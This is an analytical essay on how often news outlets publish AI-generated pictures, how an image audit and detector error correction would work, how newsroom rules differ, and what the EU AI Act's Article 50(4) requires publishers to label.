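In November 2023 the Australian site Crikey reported that Adobe's stock library was selling AI-generated pictures of the war in Gaza. Other outlets repeated the story, and some implied that newsrooms were using such pictures without knowing it. *So Far, A.I.-Generated Images of Current Events Seem Rare in News Stories*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, examined whether this was happening. The blogger searched Adobe Stock for terms such as "Russia Ukraine war", kept only the results marked as AI-generated, and sorted them by number of downloads. The blogger then ran the popular ones that looked like photographs through Google's reverse image search, which finds other pages carrying the same picture, and contacted organisations that had used them.

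The search found few of these pictures at legitimate news outlets and none at high-profile ones, although fake local news sites used many more. Three small outlets had used generated war pictures. The publisher of one, the Georgia news site Now Habersham, said the staff had "overlooked the notation that it was A.I.-generated" and replaced the picture with a real photograph. The Sheffield Telegraph, the French science site Futura and Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science had published unlabelled generated pictures of wildfires, floods or typhoons.

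The advantage of this method is that it needs no detector, because the seller had already marked the pictures as AI-generated and the writer only had to find out where they went. But Adobe is a minor supplier of news photography, and customers who filter its library for editorial pictures never see the generated ones. The search also missed pictures that editors made in-house, and it can't give a rate because the writer didn't count how many news pictures the outlets published in total. Pixel Envy called the method "not perfect and certainly not comprehensive". The search is good evidence that Adobe's generated war pictures had not fooled major newsrooms in late 2023, but image generators have improved greatly since then.

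For a 2026 article, Deutsche Welle's DW Innovation searched the web for newsrooms that had used synthetic cover pictures and found only a handful. It describes AI imagery in quality journalism as "rare, bounded, and contested". Two magazines, Brains and Soleish, had run fully synthetic covers without being open about it, and a professional photographer criticised them. The Manila Bulletin had illustrated a story about the Southeast Asian Games with a comic-style generated picture of athletes, although real photographs were available.

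A web search can find only the pictures that an outlet announced or somebody complained about. The survey therefore shows that open use and public disputes are uncommon at established outlets, but it can't show whether undisclosed use is also uncommon, because unnoticed cases wouldn't appear in the search results.

Interviews can reveal some uses of generated pictures that searches miss. In June 2025, Vandendaele, a journalism scholar at Leiden University, reported on conversations she and her colleagues had with dozens of photo editors, visual journalists and other experts in the Netherlands. National newspapers and broadcasters used generated pictures sparingly if at all, while regional outlets experimented more. For *A Rupture in Photojournalism Practices?*, Spaggiari and Gemini (2026) interviewed 15 photo editors and photographers in Italy. Their findings suggest that generated pictures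 could continue an older trend towards illustration rather than break with it. If so, an editor who has always used posed stock photographs for certain stories might switch to generated pictures and see no need to disclose it. Neither study was designed to measure how often newsrooms use generated pictures without saying so.

### How an image audit would work

Researchers have shown on social media that large image audits are feasible. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) examined almost 15 million Twitter profile pictures from March 2023 and identified 7,723 generated faces, or 0.052 per cent. Ready-made detectors were unsuitable because Twitter resizes and compresses every upload, so they uploaded thousands of real and generated faces to Twitter, downloaded them again and trained a detector on those copies. They labelled samples by hand and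 estimated that 1.4 per cent of the pictures it flagged were not generated and that it missed about 3 per cent of the fakes.

Researchers looking for fake faces on Twitter had one advantage that a news auditor would lack, because most of those faces were thought to come from a single website whose software put the eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same place every time. A generated news picture can show anything and come from any generator.

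A simple random sample of news pictures would contain mostly agency photographs and few pictures from the small sites where AI use may be highest. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with 5.1 million webpages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They took extra pages from rare kinds of site, then weighted the results to match each kind's real share of the web. An audit of news pictures could do the same for local newspapers.

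The auditor must also decide what counts as one picture. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, describes in *Visualizing The Network Of Image Sharing Across The Global News Landscape* how it runs news pictures through a reverse image search that returns up to 200 other pages with the same image. If 200 sites publish one agency photograph, an auditor could count one picture or 200 uses. Counting uses makes sense for estimating how often readers see synthetic pictures, but counting each decision once makes more sense for estimating how often editors choose them.

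A single detector may not be accurate enough. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested three freely available detectors on 2,000 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 older photographs from Flickr. One caught 85 per cent of the generated pictures but wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the photographs. Another wrongly flagged only one photograph but caught just 7.5 per cent of the generated pictures. On a smaller set of 400 images, Ali added a commercial detector and a check for SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, which OpenAI had also begun to use. Requiring at least two of the five methods to agree caught 91.5 per cent of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the photographs.

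The watermark check alone found only 36 of the 200 generated pictures, largely because OpenAI had started adding the watermark partway through the week they came from. It didn't flag any of the photographs. An auditor can therefore treat a watermark as strong evidence that AI was involved, but can't assume that a picture without one is a photograph.

The auditor then has to check the captions and credits for labels. The auditor should save each page on the day of publication, because outlets often remove a picture after a complaint. The Times and The Sun removed the earthquake picture without adding a note.

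Finally, the auditor can ask editors where the suspicious pictures came from, though some will not know. Vandendaele reports that the Dutch broadcaster NOS aired a generated picture of a penguin without realising it was synthetic. One of her interviewees also spoke of "a kind of secrecy among journalists" about AI. Asking for the photographer's name or the original file would probably be more useful than asking "Did you use AI?", because an editor who had been fooled would answer no.

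### False alarms and the true rate

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 news pictures, of which 1 per cent are synthetic, and runs them through a detector. It catches 90 per cent of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, though the error rates are close to those Ali measured when two methods agreed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
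| Synthetic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not synthetic | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 288 pictures, but only 90 of them, or 31 per cent, are synthetic. Counting every flagged picture as synthetic would give a share of 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the true share of 1 per cent. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 99 times as many genuine pictures as synthetic ones, so even a small error rate on genuine pictures produces more flags than the synthetic pictures do. The rarer synthetic pictures are, the smaller the proportion of flags that are correct. *AI Detectors are Poor Western Blot Classifiers* (2024), a study of three online detectors and pictures from a laboratory test for proteins, includes the same kind of calculation for different shares of fakes.

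An auditor who knows the error rates can still recover the true share. If none of the 10,000 pictures were synthetic, the detector would flag 2 per cent of them, or 200. Each time a synthetic picture replaces a genuine one, the expected number of flags rises by 0.88, because the chance of a flag goes from 2 to 90 per cent. The auditor has 88 flags more than 200, and 88 divided by 0.88 is 100 synthetic pictures. As a formula:

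true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%. Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It estimates how many pictures are synthetic but not which ones. An auditor could responsibly report that about 100 of the 10,000 were synthetic, but publishing a list of the 288 flagged pictures would mean wrongly accusing the suppliers of 198 of them.

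The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent but the real rate were 2.5 per cent, the estimate would be about 1.6 per cent instead of 1, and if the real rate were 1.5 per cent, it would be about 0.4. Ali's figure of 2 per cent rests on four false alarms among 200 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. That range is far too wide for measuring something that may affect one picture in a hundred. The Maryland team had an easier task, because their detector's false-alarm rate was tiny compared with the 9 per cent it flagged.

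To measure false alarms, an auditor needs thousands of pictures that are certainly not synthetic. Visokay and colleagues used webpages from before 2022, since hardly any of them could contain AI text, and the raw flag rates for those years were well above the corrected estimates. A newspaper's own pictures from 2019 could serve the same purpose. However, newer phones process photographs more heavily, and a detector might flag those photographs more often, so the auditor should also include recent photographs whose raw files an agency can produce. Visokay and colleagues also let their detectors' error rates differ between kinds of site, which would matter for news too if small newspapers compress their pictures more than large ones.

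### Why lists of incidents mislead

Without an audit, people tend to rely on lists of known cases, such as *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), the British trade magazine Press Gazette's live tracker of scandals and mistakes. These lists are useful for learning how things go wrong, but they leave out cases nobody noticed. Only a minority of the people interviewed for RMIT University's *Generative AI & Journalism* (2025) felt confident that they had ever come across AI-generated or AI-edited content in journalism.

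Lists of incidents can also exaggerate how often this happens. A list could count the Afghan earthquake case as one incident, two pictures, five outlets or nine uses. The Baltimore Sun's cartoon of 4 September would appear on many lists of AI scandals, although the paper had labelled it. Some accusations are wrong. Pixel Envy looked up the pages that carried one generated picture from the Crikey story and found that a few cited an article that had used it to show how realistic such pictures can look.

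OpenAI's adoption of SynthID in 2026 made many more generated pictures easy to identify, so fact-checkers could expose more cases each month even if editors published no more of these pictures than before. A growing list of exposed cases therefore does not prove that newsrooms are using more generated pictures.

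## What newsroom rules allow and forbid

Newsrooms set their own rules, and many publish none, so even a perfect audit would not show how many generated pictures broke them. The closest thing American journalists have to a common standard is the Society of Professional Journalists' voluntary code of ethics. In 2026 the society drafted its first revision in 12 years, largely because of AI, as Noveck (2026) reported in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*. The draft covers all of journalism in 967 words, so editors will still have to work out most of the details for pictures themselves.

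Newsrooms have to decide whether staff may generate pictures at all, whether it matters that a picture looks like a photograph, what to tell readers, and who approves the result. The table compares answers from the Associated Press, The Austin Chronicle (a Texas weekly), CYBR.SEC.Media (a small cybersecurity news site), and the journalism institute Poynter. The Associated Press's answers come from its 2023 rules, which Barrett explained in *Standards around generative AI*, and CYBR.SEC.Media's come from its practice, which Brenner (2026) described in *AI-Generated Images in Journalism*. Poynter (2025) offers a model policy that newsrooms can adapt and publish.

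| | May staff generate pictures? | Does photorealism matter? | What do readers learn? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2023 | In effect no, though AI artwork may run when it is the subject of a story | The test is whether a picture falsely depicts reality | A caption label on any such artwork | No named approver; journalists leave out anything they doubt |
| The Austin Chronicle | No | No, the ban includes illustrations | Nothing to label | Nobody |
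| CYBR.SEC.Media | Yes, in place of stock photographs | Yes, Brenner prefers an obviously artificial style | An explicit label, above all if readers might take the picture for a photograph | Brenner makes the pictures and judges them |
| Poynter's model policy | Sparingly, for example to show what no camera could | No separate rule | How and why the newsroom made the picture | Editors review every picture |

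The most detailed count of newsroom policies on AI images, now old, comes from T. J. Thomson and colleagues' interviews with photo editors at 16 leading outlets in seven countries. Zheng reported in April 2024 that just over a third of the outlets had a policy specifically for AI images. Two outlets barred staff from generating any images, and three barred only photorealistic ones. Others allowed generated images if the story was about AI.

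*How to Develop AI Guidelines*, a guide the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published in July 2026, states that most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generating images, but it gives no count. Newsrooms may have become stricter since 2024, but the two findings could also be consistent, because CJR's statement covers only newsrooms with AI policies. Just over a third of 16 outlets is about six. If the five outlets with bans were among those six, most outlets with an image policy already had some kind of ban in 2024.

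Davis and Attard's *The morass is just getting ... deeper and deeper and deeper* describes two rounds of research in Australian newsrooms. In the first, they found almost no use of generative AI to make pictures, audio or other synthetic media for publication. By the second, journalists had found some low-risk uses and were a little less worried, but they still made little with AI that audiences would see.

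In an article for Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, Thomson ranked the photo editors' worries. They worried most that generated pictures would mislead people, even when nobody intended it. They also worried, in descending order, about the threat to photographers' and illustrators' jobs, copyright, and the difficulty of knowing whether AI had made or edited a picture.

### Arguments for a ban

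Manuela Kasper-Claridge, then editor-in-chief of Deutsche Welle, wrote in 2023 that the broadcaster saw "no value in publishing photorealistic images generated by AI". DW Innovation defends this kind of restraint on the grounds that news photography depends on witnessing. If an outlet also publishes convincing invented images, readers have less reason to believe that someone was there to record what its photographs show.

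This argument supports a ban on pictures that look like photographs, but it applies much less to cartoons, which nobody mistakes for eyewitness records. Deutsche Welle makes roughly the same distinction. It rejects photorealistic images but is experimenting with 3D reconstructions of places that cameras cannot enter.

A ban also protects readers who never see the caption. One editor told Thomson's team that however clearly a caption identified a picture as AI-generated, there would still be "a shockingly large amount of people who won't see that part". Thomson gave the example of the AI-generated pictures of the Pope in a Balenciaga coat, which many people believed because they spread without context. Even if a newspaper labels a picture on its own site, people may share it without the label.

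The Austin Chronicle goes further than Deutsche Welle and bars its editorial staff from using AI to generate photographs, video or illustrations, "or even to brainstorm ideas", although they may use Photoshop to remove the background from an image for an illustration. With a ban this broad, editors don't have to decide whether an AI image is too realistic. However, it also rules out the use that the editors in Thomson's study were most comfortable with, making illustrations that don't look like photographs.

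The Associated Press's 2023 rules were a little less clear than their reputation suggests. They barred generative changes to photographs and prohibited the agency from distributing generated images that it knew or suspected were false depictions of reality. The rules made an exception for AI artwork that was itself the news. They did not directly address obviously invented drawings, such as one illustrating a story about interest rates. Staff could not use ChatGPT to create anything for publication, but the rules did not name other image generators.

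The Associated Press revised its guidelines in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists the permitted uses as early research, translation, transcription, summaries, headlines, search optimisation, and grammar and spelling help, all subject to a journalist's review. None of these involves making a picture, but the list doesn't show whether the agency kept its 2023 wording on images.

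Thomson argued against banning generative AI outright, saying that a ban would put an outlet at a disadvantage and be "almost impossible to enforce". He also pointed out that AI can recognise faces and objects in photographs and help to write captions. Those uses are a good reason not to ban all AI, but an outlet could allow them and still forbid generated pictures. His point about enforcement is harder to answer, because a freelance illustrator can redraw a generated sketch by hand and leave little trace of it, whereas an editor can ask a photographer for the raw file.

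### Permission with a label

The Bulwark and Dennik N both use Midjourney openly, and Germany's Die Zeit sometimes experiments with AI visuals, including elaborate animations, according to DW Innovation. Brenner explains more fully why a small site might do the same. Cybersecurity news moves fast and every story needs an image, which for years meant searching stock libraries for the usual hooded figures and padlocks. He would rather have a picture that explains the story. One of his examples is AI-written code that passes more security tests yet still contains dangerous flaws, which can't be photographed and which a stock library is unlikely to illustrate.

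As a precaution, Brenner chooses robots, surreal scenes and other conventions that readers increasingly recognise as artificial. He also thinks publishers should label generated images, because a picture that looks plainly artificial to him may still confuse someone else.

Generated pictures can also accompany a serious investigation. Jaemark Tordecilla used AI to adapt Sheila Coronel's "The Making of Edgar Matobato", an article based on the confessions of a hired killer in the Philippines' drug war. He generated abstract images and animations, a voice-over and a musical score, and published a detailed account of how he did it. Abstract images carry little risk of being mistaken for evidence, whereas realistic pictures would have looked like evidence of killings that no camera had recorded.

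### Are stock photographs any more honest?

Supporters of generated pictures often compare them with posed stock photographs. They argue that a generated picture of a patient is no less honest than a photograph of a model playing one, and that an editor can make the generated picture fit the story better.

The comparison works well for objects and ideas. Thomson notes that stock images of bitcoin all look much the same. Bitcoin has no physical form, so a photograph of a shiny coin with a "B" on it is already a symbol, and readers lose nothing if the coin is AI-generated instead.

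Pictures of people are different, because readers expect the person shown to be real, even if that person is a model. This expectation may weaken as readers get used to generated pictures. A caption saying that the picture is AI-generated would correct it immediately, but only for readers who read captions.

Supporters value generated pictures most for their close fit to the story, but that fit can make them more misleading than stock photographs. A stock photograph of a hooded hacker is plainly generic. But if an editor illustrated an attack on a rural hospital with a photorealistic generated picture of a nurse at a locked computer in a small ward, many readers would reasonably assume that it showed the hospital in the story. Brenner avoids this problem by making his pictures look artificial.

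Even if the comparison succeeds, it shows at most that editors may use the picture, and gives them no reason to hide where it came from. An editor who omits the label because readers would object accepts that readers see a difference between the two kinds of picture.

Generators can also misrepresent the people they depict. One photo editor in Thomson's study asked for a South Asian woman in a top and trousers, described the clothes in detail, and kept getting a woman in a sari. DW Innovation warns that AI pictures of a particular neighbourhood or community could add to the ways news media already misrepresent such places. Stock libraries also contain stereotypes, but a stock photograph of a woman in a sari at least shows what one real woman wore.

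This is a better argument for careful review than for a ban. An editor who notices the sari can reject the picture, and newer generators follow detailed requests more closely than those of early 2024. Bias is harder to notice when each picture looks plausible and only the whole set is skewed, for instance if every generated patient in a year of health stories is thin and young. A label wouldn't help here, because readers could absorb the stereotype even from a picture they knew was AI-generated.

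The objection about livelihoods is separate from honesty, because a photographer loses the same fee whether or not the outlet labels the replacement. Brenner says he doesn't want to push designers and photographers out of their professions. His site mostly used stock libraries before, so each generated picture probably costs someone a small licence fee rather than a commission, but those fees add up if thousands of sites do the same. Editors in Thomson's study disagreed about how bad the effect would be. One in Europe expected people skilled with AI tools to replace those who weren't. Another imagined AI taking over dull jobs, such as photographing objects on a white background, leaving staff photographers more time for creative work.

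Copyright adds to the grievance, as it did for the cartoonists who wrote to The Baltimore Sun. Adobe and Getty say they trained their image generators only on material they own or license, but Digital Content Next notes that Adobe turned out to have trained its model partly on Midjourney images. Brenner hopes for a system that pays creators but admits that he doesn't have a satisfying answer to every complaint. I think the livelihood and copyright objections are the strongest against labelled generated illustrations, because careful captions and editing don't address them.

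### Case by case

Poynter published its first AI guidelines for newsrooms in March 2024 and added a section on visuals in June 2025, after editors asked what their picture teams could do. Poynter warns that generated visuals expose newsrooms to "the most risk in regards to audience trust". It recommends human coverage where possible and puts accuracy ahead of looks, but it leaves newsrooms to decide whether to ban generated pictures or permit them in certain circumstances with disclosure. Kelly McBride, who leads Poynter's ethics centre, explained that journalism ethics work best with local autonomy.

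This approach lets an editor weigh things a general rule would miss. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation used it for a documentary about the late Rolf Harris, an entertainer and convicted paedophile. The producers considered using AI to recreate his voice reading his letters. They asked how they would tell the audience, whether anyone could be misled and how that would affect trust, and in the end used real recordings. The case involved sound, but a picture editor could ask the same questions.

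Exceptions can become too wide. Poynter lists among its values that newsrooms should not manipulate real people and events, but its model policy lets a newsroom use AI to alter them only if this is "clearly labeled and editorially justified". An editor who wants to use a picture can nearly always find a justification, so a newsroom that adopts this wording should list the reasons it accepts, such as hiding the face of a witness in danger.

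The effect of a rule also depends on who gives approval, and whether they approve the AI tool or each picture. At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets monthly to test AI tools against the agency's standards before approving them, and can withdraw a tool if something goes wrong. The Wall Street Journal's AI task force includes sceptics as well as enthusiasts, with members from the photo and standards teams. These groups can choose suitable tools and write good rules, but a committee that meets monthly can't inspect every picture. Nine News probably had no objection to Photoshop before it aired the altered picture of Georgie Purcell. Poynter's model policy, which has editors review each generated picture, would have helped more in that case than vetting the software, provided someone realised the picture was partly generated.

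Staff also have to know the rules. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that its AI policy was "not at all important" and doubted that anyone looked at it. He relied instead on a shared editorial culture. Reuters requires everyone to take updated AI training each year, and The Wall Street Journal planned a summer 2026 session on detecting AI images.

### Editing software

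A photographer can break a ban on generated content without realising it. In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, or later updates, on its assignments. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), its email warned that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users". The Times was also concerned that the photographs' metadata, the information stored inside a picture file, might identify them as AI-generated. Adobe says its programs automatically record the use of certain generative tools in the metadata, and that users can't turn this off.

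The Verge reported the email on 24 November but did not identify the features, and Adobe had not yet answered its questions. The new version can enlarge pictures with generated detail, and its Remove tool now also erases an object's shadow and reflection. Many agencies let photographers clean a speck of dust from the sky. If Adobe counts the Remove tool as generative, a photographer who used it for this could deliver a genuine photograph with an AI record attached.

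Avoiding one version of Photoshop makes accidental use of AI less likely, but it will not keep AI out of the newspaper's photographs, because older versions also have generative tools. The photojournalist Palmer (2025) proposed a more lasting remedy, a "Photoshop Neutral" that could edit images but not fabricate them.

Smaller papers face the same problem when a designer extends a picture to fit the page. *New tools in Photoshop elicit warning*, from NNA, the American association of community newspapers, gives the example of adding more buildings to a picture of a family in front of some buildings in New York. This may be harmless in stock art for an advertisement, one of the association's examples, but the designer would use the same button on a news photograph.

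World Press Photo, which runs the best-known contest for news photography, has much stricter rules. In 2023 it planned to admit generated images to its Open Format category but changed its mind after several days of criticism, according to its *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*. Entries in the main categories must now come from a camera, and any use of generative fill automatically disqualifies them, according to *What counts as manipulation*. Entrants may not even copy part of a photograph along its border to make a neater crop.

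The 2026 rules are even stricter. According to Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, they ban AI enlargement, including two named products, and phone pictures taken in any mode but the standard one. Portrait mode, panoramas and HDR, which combines exposures to capture both bright and dark areas, disqualify an entry. Dewis, a photographer, points out that this excludes a good deal of ordinary, honest photography. A contest can be this strict because photographers choose to enter and World Press Photo has time for four separate verification processes. A news desk that refused every panorama would sometimes have to turn down the only picture of an event.

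### Pictures from outside the newsroom

Most of these rules govern what staff make, but many news pictures come from outside the newsroom. The Associated Press's 2023 rules also covered outside material. Journalists were supposed to look for the original source, run a reverse image search and check whether trusted media had similar reports. If they had any doubt, they were supposed to leave the material out. The British papers that published the Afghan earthquake pictures could have followed the same steps.

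Republished stories are harder to control. A newsroom that bans AI-generated pictures can still publish one in a partner's article if the partner's rules allow them. It could ask partners to label such pictures, but its staff would still have to read the labels, which the staff of Now Habersham failed to do with a stock picture. A newsroom could also exclude AI-generated images from its stock-library searches, but this works only if sellers label their pictures honestly.

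Newspapers with the same owner can also act differently. Reach owns both the Mirror and the Daily Express. The Mirror removed the earthquake pictures, but one of those pictures stayed at the top of a Daily Express page.

Newsroom rules on AI often don't cover advertising. The Austin Chronicle's sales team encourages advertisers to use the paper's own designers, but the paper accepts in its policy that some AI-generated logos and graphics are now unavoidable. Readers may see AI-generated pictures in the paper's ads, although its journalists can't use AI even to brainstorm ideas for pictures.

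## What the law requires publishers to label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required publishers in the European Union to label some AI-generated pictures. The duty falls on deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper that generates a picture. If the result is a "deep fake", the deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The Act defines this term much more broadly than people usually do. It can cover an illustration that an editor made in good faith, as well as a trick such as a video that puts false words in a politician's mouth.

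The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted guidance on the article on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. Its official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), addresses national authorities as well as companies, so the guidance will probably shape how those authorities judge publishers. The guidance itself, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and it could read the definition more narrowly than the Commission does.

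### Four criteria for a deep fake

A picture is a deep fake only if it meets all four criteria that the Commission finds in the Act's definition. Its resemblance to its subject must be "appreciable", which means highly similar but not necessarily identical. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. An "entity" here is an animal or other living thing, and an "event" is any realistic scene or situation, so the list covers almost everything a news picture could show.

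The person or thing depicted must also be "existing", which the Commission takes to cover anything that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". This includes a believable invented person, because such a picture can deceive people too. The Commission excludes dragons, elephants driving cars and people who fly unaided.

The most contestable part of the guidance is the Commission's reading of "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) calls "existing" the key word because the definition targets content that could create risks of impersonation. A picture of an invented hospital patient impersonates nobody in particular. The Commission's reading fits the Act's wider aim of preventing deception, but in ordinary English a person who could plausibly exist is not an existing person. A publisher fined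 over such a picture would have a serious argument against the fine in court.

Finally, the picture must falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns how the picture was made, including whether real people took part, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. The generated pictures of the Afghan earthquake gave readers a roughly accurate idea of the disaster, but they falsely appeared to be authentic photographs taken in Kunar.

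Whether a picture meets the EU's definition doesn't depend on the publisher's intentions. Nine News, an Australian broadcaster, blamed automation in Photoshop for its altered picture of Georgie Purcell. The broadcast came before the EU's rules and was probably outside their scope, but if an EU broadcaster did the same today, that explanation would not take the picture outside the definition.

Photorealism makes a picture more likely to count as a deep fake, but it is not decisive. The Commission's example of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower falls outside the definition, presumably even if the picture is photorealistic. Publishers also have to consider where a picture will appear and what its audience expects. For example, viewers expect the places in a documentary to be real, but don't expect the same of a forest in a video game.

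A publisher must consider more than the average reader. A picture that fools only children, older people or others with little experience of AI may still be a deep fake if they are a foreseeable part of the audience. A newspaper with an open website has such readers every day, but it does not have to anticipate everyone who might copy a picture from a page meant only for subscribers.

### Reviewed articles are exempt, but reviewed pictures are not

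Article 50(4) also covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but with a large exemption. The publisher needs no label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The European Commission expects the review to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spell-check or a quick approval is not enough. An editor who lets AI make substantive changes after signing off loses the exemption.

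The exemption for text that an editor has reviewed does not cover pictures. Suppose an editor in Lyon uses AI to draft an article about flooding and to make a realistic picture of a flooded street, then reviews both with equal care. Only the picture needs a label. A reader who sees "AI" on the picture and nothing on the article could easily conclude that a person wrote the article.

Almost none of the flagged articles that the Maryland researchers read disclosed AI use. EU newspapers could lawfully publish such articles without an AI label after a proper review, even if a chatbot wrote every word.

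There is a reasonable case for treating generated text and generated images differently. An editor can check a sentence about the flood against a police report, and if it is true, it is true whoever or whatever wrote it. But checking cannot make a generated image of a street a record of a real one. This argument is strongest for images used as evidence, though the labelling duty also covers realistic illustrations that no editor presents as records.

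### Satire and hidden marks

Deployers must also disclose deep fakes in films, games and other evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but they may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for instance in a film's credits.

News reporting can't use the option for artistic or satirical work. The audience must be able to see that the work is artistic or satirical, and the European Commission excludes content that is exclusively informative, giving news reporting as an example. A picture that is both informative and creative counts as informative and needs the ordinary label. For example, a news illustration of a flooded street needs that label even if an editor made the creative choice to ask the generator for dramatic light.

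Companies that make image generators have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their output. A publisher can't rely on these marks instead of a label, because readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software or extra steps. For the same reason, a sentence in the website's terms of use does not count as disclosure.

### Five pictures

Suppose an EU newspaper uses AI to make or edit each of these pictures in December 2026, then publishes it on its open website.

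| Picture | Must the newspaper label it? | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic scene of an invented flood | Yes | Inference, but a short step from the criteria, which cover realistic events that could happen |
| A satirical cartoon of a minister | Probably not if it looks drawn; a lighter label if it looks real | The guidelines for realistic satire; inference for the drawing |
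| A colour-corrected photograph | No, in ordinary cases | The guidelines, which list colour correction among minor edits |
| A photograph with a substantially altered background | Probably | The guidelines, which warn about such edits to journalistic images but stop short of a firm rule |
| A realistic picture of a generic patient | Probably | Inference |

In one of the Commission's examples, an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image of a historical event is not a deep fake, which suggests that a cartoon of a minister isn't one either. In another example, a manipulated image that puts a real politician in a scene plainly meant to mock a policy is a deep fake, but qualifies as satire. The Baltimore Sun's cartoon with a likeness of the city's mayor resembles the first example, so the paper may have printed a label that EU law would not have required. If the picture had looked like a photograph,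 the critic's complaint that it contained no satire would have raised a legal question as well as an artistic one.

An altered background is harder to classify, because the Commission lists removing a passer-by as an edit that could be insignificant, while many newsrooms forbid it in news photographs. Context can still make such an edit significant. For example, when the Asbury Park Press cut a man out of a news picture, it changed what the picture recorded.

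The Commission is also stricter with journalism than with advertising. It considers extending the background in an advertisement likely to have only a minor effect, but warns about substantial changes to journalistic images that go beyond "standard technical, editorial practices". This phrase could give voluntary newsroom rules some legal weight. If hardly any picture desks let staff use AI to add people to the edge of a rally photo, a newspaper that does so will struggle to argue that it is standard practice.

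Whether a generated picture of a generic patient needs a label depends on two disputed points: whether the word "existing" in the law covers an invented person, as the Commission believes, and whether readers used to posed stock photographs expect the picture to be authentic. The Commission treats the involvement of real human beings as part of authenticity, which favours a label. The law also covers objects, so a generated stethoscope raises the same question, but far fewer readers would care whether the stethoscope existed.

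### Pictures that the outlet did not make

An outlet is a deployer when it decides to use an AI system and how to use it. The journalist who types the request is not a separate deployer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the outlet also remains the deployer when a freelancer operates the system on its behalf and under its control.

An outlet that only republishes someone else's AI-generated picture is not a deployer. The European Commission excludes broadcasters and others who only pass on third-party content, or who receive it without authority over the AI system that made it. If five newspapers in Paris had unknowingly published the Afghan earthquake pictures this autumn, Article 50(4) would not have required them to label the pictures, even after a fact-checker identified them as AI-generated. The Commission strongly encourages such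 outlets to keep existing labels and help people recognise AI content, and notes that other laws or professional codes may require a label.

The person who made the picture may have no duty to label it either. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, including posting deep fakes on social media. Article 50(4) therefore largely excludes accidental publication. A newspaper could mistake a hobbyist's fake disaster picture for a real one and print it on the front page without anyone owing readers a label.

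By inference from the same principles, a newspaper that licenses a finished picture from a stock library is probably not a deployer, because it had no say in how the contributor used AI. The contributor who generated the picture for sale probably is one, as is a library that generates pictures itself. Deployers whose content passes through several companies should take proportionate steps, such as contract conditions, to ensure the label reaches the audience. But if the seller marks the picture clearly and the newspaper overlooks the notice, as Now Habersham did, this article still does not seem to require the newspaper to label the picture.

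A newspaper becomes a deployer when an editor uses the picture library's own image generator, because the newspaper is then making a picture rather than buying one. It can also become a deployer by using AI to alter a picture it bought.

The law is less clear about commissioned work. A company that orders an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether to use AI is not a deployer. By analogy, a newspaper might not be one if it orders an illustration without asking how the illustrator will make it. This gives editors an unfortunate reason not to ask, but a newspaper that closely directs a freelancer's use of AI can't escape responsibility this way.

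Publishers outside the EU may also be deployers. The Commission applies the labelling duty when they foresee their pictures being used in the EU, and it counts posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as one way of authorising its distribution there. On that reading, a realistic picture on an American news site could need an EU label. It is unclear whether an EU country's authorities would pursue a small American newspaper.

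### The Code of Practice and the icon

Publishers that want a more predictable way to comply can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. Publishers that use other methods must show that those methods are also adequate.

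Signatories to the Code must use an icon or label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". Readers must be able to notice it without clicking or paying sustained attention. It must normally sit inside the picture, for example in the top right corner, or be overlaid on it by the web page. The Code allows a label beside the picture for artistic and satirical works, which implies that an ordinary credit line under a news picture would not be enough for a signatory. A publisher that has not signed could still argue that a clear caption satisfies the Act.

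A label on the picture reaches people who skip captions. Unlike a caption, it usually stays with the picture when people share it, although anyone can crop out a label in the corner.

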